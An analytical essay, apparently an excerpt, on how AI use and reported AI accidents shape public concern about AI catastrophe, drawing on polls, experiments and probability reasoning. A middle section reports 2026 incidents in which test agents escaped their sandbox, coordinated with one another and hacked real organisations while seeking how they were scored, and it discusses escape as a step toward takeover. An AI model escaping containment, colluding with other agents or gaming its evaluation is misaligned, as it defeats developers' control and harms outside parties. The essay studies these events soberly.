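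This fits the prediction, but people who already like AI may use it more, and Gallup says it can't tell whether using AI builds trust or the reverse. Comparing countries suggests the opposite of the prediction, since the most worried countries are largely ones where people use AI a lot. But those countries also differ from others in many ways, such as wealth and news coverage, so the comparison isn't good evidence that use causes worry.

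The difference between users and others was much smaller in a July 2026 survey of 5,154 Americans. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Daily users made up 27% of the population, so about 51% of everyone else must have been worried. Users may be less self-selected than when only enthusiasts used AI, because 31% of employed adults now say their job requires it.

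Use of AI and concern about it have risen together. The table combines figures from the Rutgers survey, two Pew surveys and a Quinnipiac University poll. The figures for concern from Pew come from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026), and Quinnipiac's come from Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026).

| Survey | Measure of use | Change | Measure of concern | Change |
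|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Uses chatbots | 33% (2024) to 49% (2026) | More concerned than excited about AI | 37% (2021) to 52% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac | Uses AI to research topics | 37% (2025) to 51% (2026) | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (2025) to 55% (2026) |
| Rutgers University | Has used a major AI tool | 50% (2024) to 72% (2026) | Angry about AI | 19% (2024) to 30% (2026) |

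Harmless use has therefore not made Americans calmer about AI overall, but it may have slowed a rise in concern that had other causes, such as fear for jobs. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 71% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Trust in the companies that use AI has also fallen. Gallup (2026) found that the share of 18- to 29-year-olds with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly dropped from 30% to 20% in a year.

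The table has no questions about catastrophe, but YouGov has asked Americans how concerned they are about AI ending the human race. When it asked an early version of the question, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure was 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs, but YouGov found that it rose again after March 2025, when ChatGPT was gaining users faster than before. If the fear had been steadily losing force, concern should have kept falling.

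Following the same people over time avoids the problem that users differ from non-users. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year. Their self-reported dependence on AI rose, while their positive and negative attitudes to it both weakened. If they had learned that AI was safe and useful, their positive attitudes should have stayed as strong. The results look more like people getting used to AI and feeling less strongly about it in general. They may also have tired of the questionnaire, and a general attitude to AI is not the same as concern about catastrophe.

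### What happens when researchers assign the use

The best causal evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assigned who would use AI. In July 2023, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 working-age British adults three tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging how persuasive two texts were, and answering questions about a difficult text (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). They encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

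The people encouraged to use ChatGPT were afterwards less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity and less likely to support government limits on it. The researchers had predicted the opposite, that using AI would make attitudes more negative. Everyone in the study already had a ChatGPT account, so even a little extra use changed people's answers.

These people had probably not learned anything about safety, because three office tasks contain almost no information on whether AI threatens humanity. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT was useful, and people who see a benefit in a technology tend to think it less risky, as the affect heuristic predicts. The change therefore supports the prediction that use lowers concern, but not necessarily the explanation that people count harmless draws. The study also measured attitudes immediately after the tasks, so the change may not have lasted.

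In *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues describe a similar experiment from April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot. A short conversation with one changed some narrower opinions but not how the 220 participants felt about AI in general. But the study was small: if half the participants talked to the chatbot, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.38 standard deviations and would usually have missed an effect half that size. The British experiment could detect effects less than half as large, so the two results may not conflict.

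Both experiments used chatbots from 2023 and tested the effects of half an hour of use or less, whereas the laboratory prediction is about years of use.

Many people also seem to judge the wider danger of AI separately from their own experience with it. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and the *Washington Post*, half of Americans said AI was good for them personally, but 57% said it was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Someone who thinks this way may not see a helpful chatbot as evidence that AI is safe for everyone.

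### What a record without catastrophe shows

If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% a year, the chance of ten years without one would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 99%. A person who first thought these two rates equally likely should therefore still give the higher one a probability of about 48% after ten years without a catastrophe. The same decade would be much stronger evidence against a rate of 10% a year, because the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years would then be only 35%.

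The number of people who lived through those years makes no difference, which sets a global catastrophe apart from the seizures in the vaccine example. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children and never seen a seizure can ask 99 colleagues with as many patients each. The chance that none of the 100 doctors has seen a seizure is less than 0.1%, because each patient is a separate chance for one to occur. If she asks the same colleagues whether AI has ended human control, they can only report on the one world they all share.

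In a year, 1.2 billion weekly users add up to about 62 billion person-weeks of use. For some harms, that is an enormous record of safe use. If a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million, and each user had one conversation a week, it would happen about 1,200 times a week and somebody would notice. But for a catastrophe that affects everyone at once, all that use amounts to only one year's record.

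These calculations also assume that the danger stays the same. If it grows as AI becomes more capable, people learn even less from the early years. Hertwig and Wulff describe a similar problem with smoking. Few smokers die of lung cancer when they are young, but the risk rises steeply with age for those who continue. Nearly all young smokers therefore have the same reassuring experience, which may help explain why they see little danger in each cigarette. They can at least learn from the deaths of older smokers, but there is no older civilisation whose experience with AI we could learn from.

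People can't learn about extinction by trial and error, because nobody would survive the error. To learn about catastrophe from events as well as arguments, they have to rely on smaller failures.

### The accidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, such as writing and running programs, with little supervision. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and they were supposed to stay inside the test. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

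METR, an organisation that tests AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

Other disclosures followed. On 30 July the AI company Anthropic said its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

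The staff at Hugging Face experienced the break-in, while almost everyone else read or heard a description of it. Unlike a forecast, that description was of something that had happened. Hertwig and Wulff treat description and experience as ends of a continuum, on which a story keeps more of the original experience than a statistic does. They consider it an open question how closely learning from other people's experiences resembles learning from one's own. The flood insurance data suggest that other people's experiences have a similar but weaker effect.

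A person who clicks a button in a laboratory experiment sees the result of every click, good or bad, but newspapers report only the AI tests that go wrong. Readers therefore learn that such accidents can happen but not how often. The 700 agents in one attack also don't count as 700 separate accidents, because they shared the same test and messages.

### What signal potential predicts, and what polls show

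Research on signal potential found that people's worry about an accident depended on what it revealed, and that the death toll made no difference. The July break-in killed no one, but it revealed that agents could leave a test and attack a real company, and that their developer might not learn they were responsible until a week after the attack ended. If AI scores high on unknown risk, as seems likely, the break-in should have worried people far more than its direct damage would suggest.

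The polls so far allow only a weak test. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% of 1,277 Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was about the same size, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 12% of the time. The August poll also came after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, so the comparison leaves out the first reaction to the news.

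In the meantime, an Anthropic researcher had resigned in September over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and major AI companies had called for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% had followed the news of that call, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing. Even a large rise in concern could therefore have come from company leaders' statements rather than the agents' actions.

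Pew's June survey ended 13 days before the attack began, so repeating its question would give a cleaner comparison. The Rutgers researchers may already have the data for one, because they surveyed people between 5 July and 1 August and could compare those who answered before Hugging Face's disclosure with those who answered after it.

In the October poll, taken after the accidents became public, 73% of respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% a high risk of human extinction. Hacking, the danger closest to the accidents, got the highest figure of the three, as we would expect if recent news made it easy to imagine. But without answers to the same question from before July, we can't tell whether the news made any difference. The results do suggest that many people who worry about hacking don't equate it with extinction.

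The political response has been much weaker than the one after Three Mile Island. The Straits Times reported in September that the federal government had done little, although politicians as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon had called for action, and that the House of Representatives was in recess until November. President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax". Later that month he met the heads of several AI companies, who he said had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

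Less than three months have passed, so it is too early to conclude that the accidents had no political effect. In YouGov's September poll, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. If people interpret each accident according to their party, the same news may strengthen demands for regulation in one party and have little effect in the other.

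### A lesson about catastrophe, or a misleading one

Many scenarios of AI catastrophe include a system that gets out of the environment its developers made for it, takes actions nobody asked for and goes unnoticed for some time. All three happened in the July accident, so there is a good case that people who had dismissed such steps as science fiction should now take them more seriously.

How much this should change a person's estimate of catastrophe depends on how likely the remaining steps are. Suppose she thought there was a 20% chance that agents would ever escape a test and attack an outside target, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if they did. Her estimate for this route would have been 0.2%. After July the first figure is 100%, so her estimate should rise fivefold, but only to 1%. The accident might also lead her to raise the second figure, because OpenAI was slow to identify its agents,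 or to lower it, because people stopped them.

Hugging Face could detect the break-in, repair its systems and tell others what had happened. A catastrophe that ended human control would be larger, and it would also leave nobody able to do these things. METR described agents breaking rules to find out how a test is scored. This behavior shows that developers can't fully control what their systems do, but not that the systems want power or would keep resisting people who tried to stop them.

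The accidents could also mislead people about which dangers to expect. Someone who now pictures AI catastrophe as hacking may overlook other ways it could happen that have not been in the news, just as people overlooked the causes missing from the chart of car faults.

Repeated accidents might eventually make people calmer, too. Most people see each one end without harm to anybody they know, as people in Seoul do with missile tests. Hertwig and Wulff describe a study in which young drivers accelerated, braked and turned less sharply for at least two months after being in a severe collision. In the third month their risky driving increased again, though it stayed below its earlier level. People who only read about an accident might relax sooner, although television coverage of floods raised insurance sales for years.

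Reported AI accidents are strong evidence that developers' controls can fail, and weaker evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Whether they alarm or numb the public is still unknown. If the effect is numbing, each new disclosure should change people's answers less than the one before, even when the accidents are equally serious.

### What AI workers see

Researchers and engineers who test AI models encounter a different sample of AI behavior from the public, because they see many failures that developers correct or block before users get the product. Hertwig and Wulff suggest that many disagreements between experts and lay people come from such differences in experience.

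Suppose a model tries something forbidden in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, and the developer blocks 99% of these attempts before users can see them. An engineer who reviews 5,000 unfiltered tasks will see about five attempts. A user who gives the model 5,000 tasks has only about a 5% chance of seeing one. The engineer's sample can also mislead, because testers deliberately create situations in which a model is likely to misbehave.

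There is little evidence that investigating AI failures makes AI workers more worried. In early 2026, YouGov asked 2,177 Americans whether they were concerned that a technology would end the human race. Among people who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, compared with 41% of all adults. But most people in that industry have probably never investigated an AI failure, and the question did not mention AI.

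Knowledge seemed to matter more in the late 2024 poll on AI and extinction, where 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. However, people are poor judges of their own knowledge. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, but on average they judged only 49% of 12 statements about it correctly, compared with 48% for all adults.

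*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compared the public with AI researchers. Among the public, people who used generative AI more were less likely to think that AI systems with feelings or other subjective experiences would be dangerous to humanity. The study found no significant link among the researchers, perhaps because they already know enough about AI that everyday use doesn't change their opinion. But this doesn't prove that the two groups differ, and the question was only about AI systems with subjective experiences.

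Some researchers are very worried. After the resignation at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the company, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Journalists are more likely to report such statements than a colleague's view that the danger is small, so the reported statements don't show what the typical researcher thinks.

Even a representative survey would face self-selection again, because people who fear AI may choose to work on making it safe, while people who don't may choose to build and sell it. Their experience at work could then strengthen or weaken the opinions they already had. An engineer who regularly sees models misbehave may become more worried, but if her team keeps every failure contained, she too builds up a long record in which nothing terrible happened.
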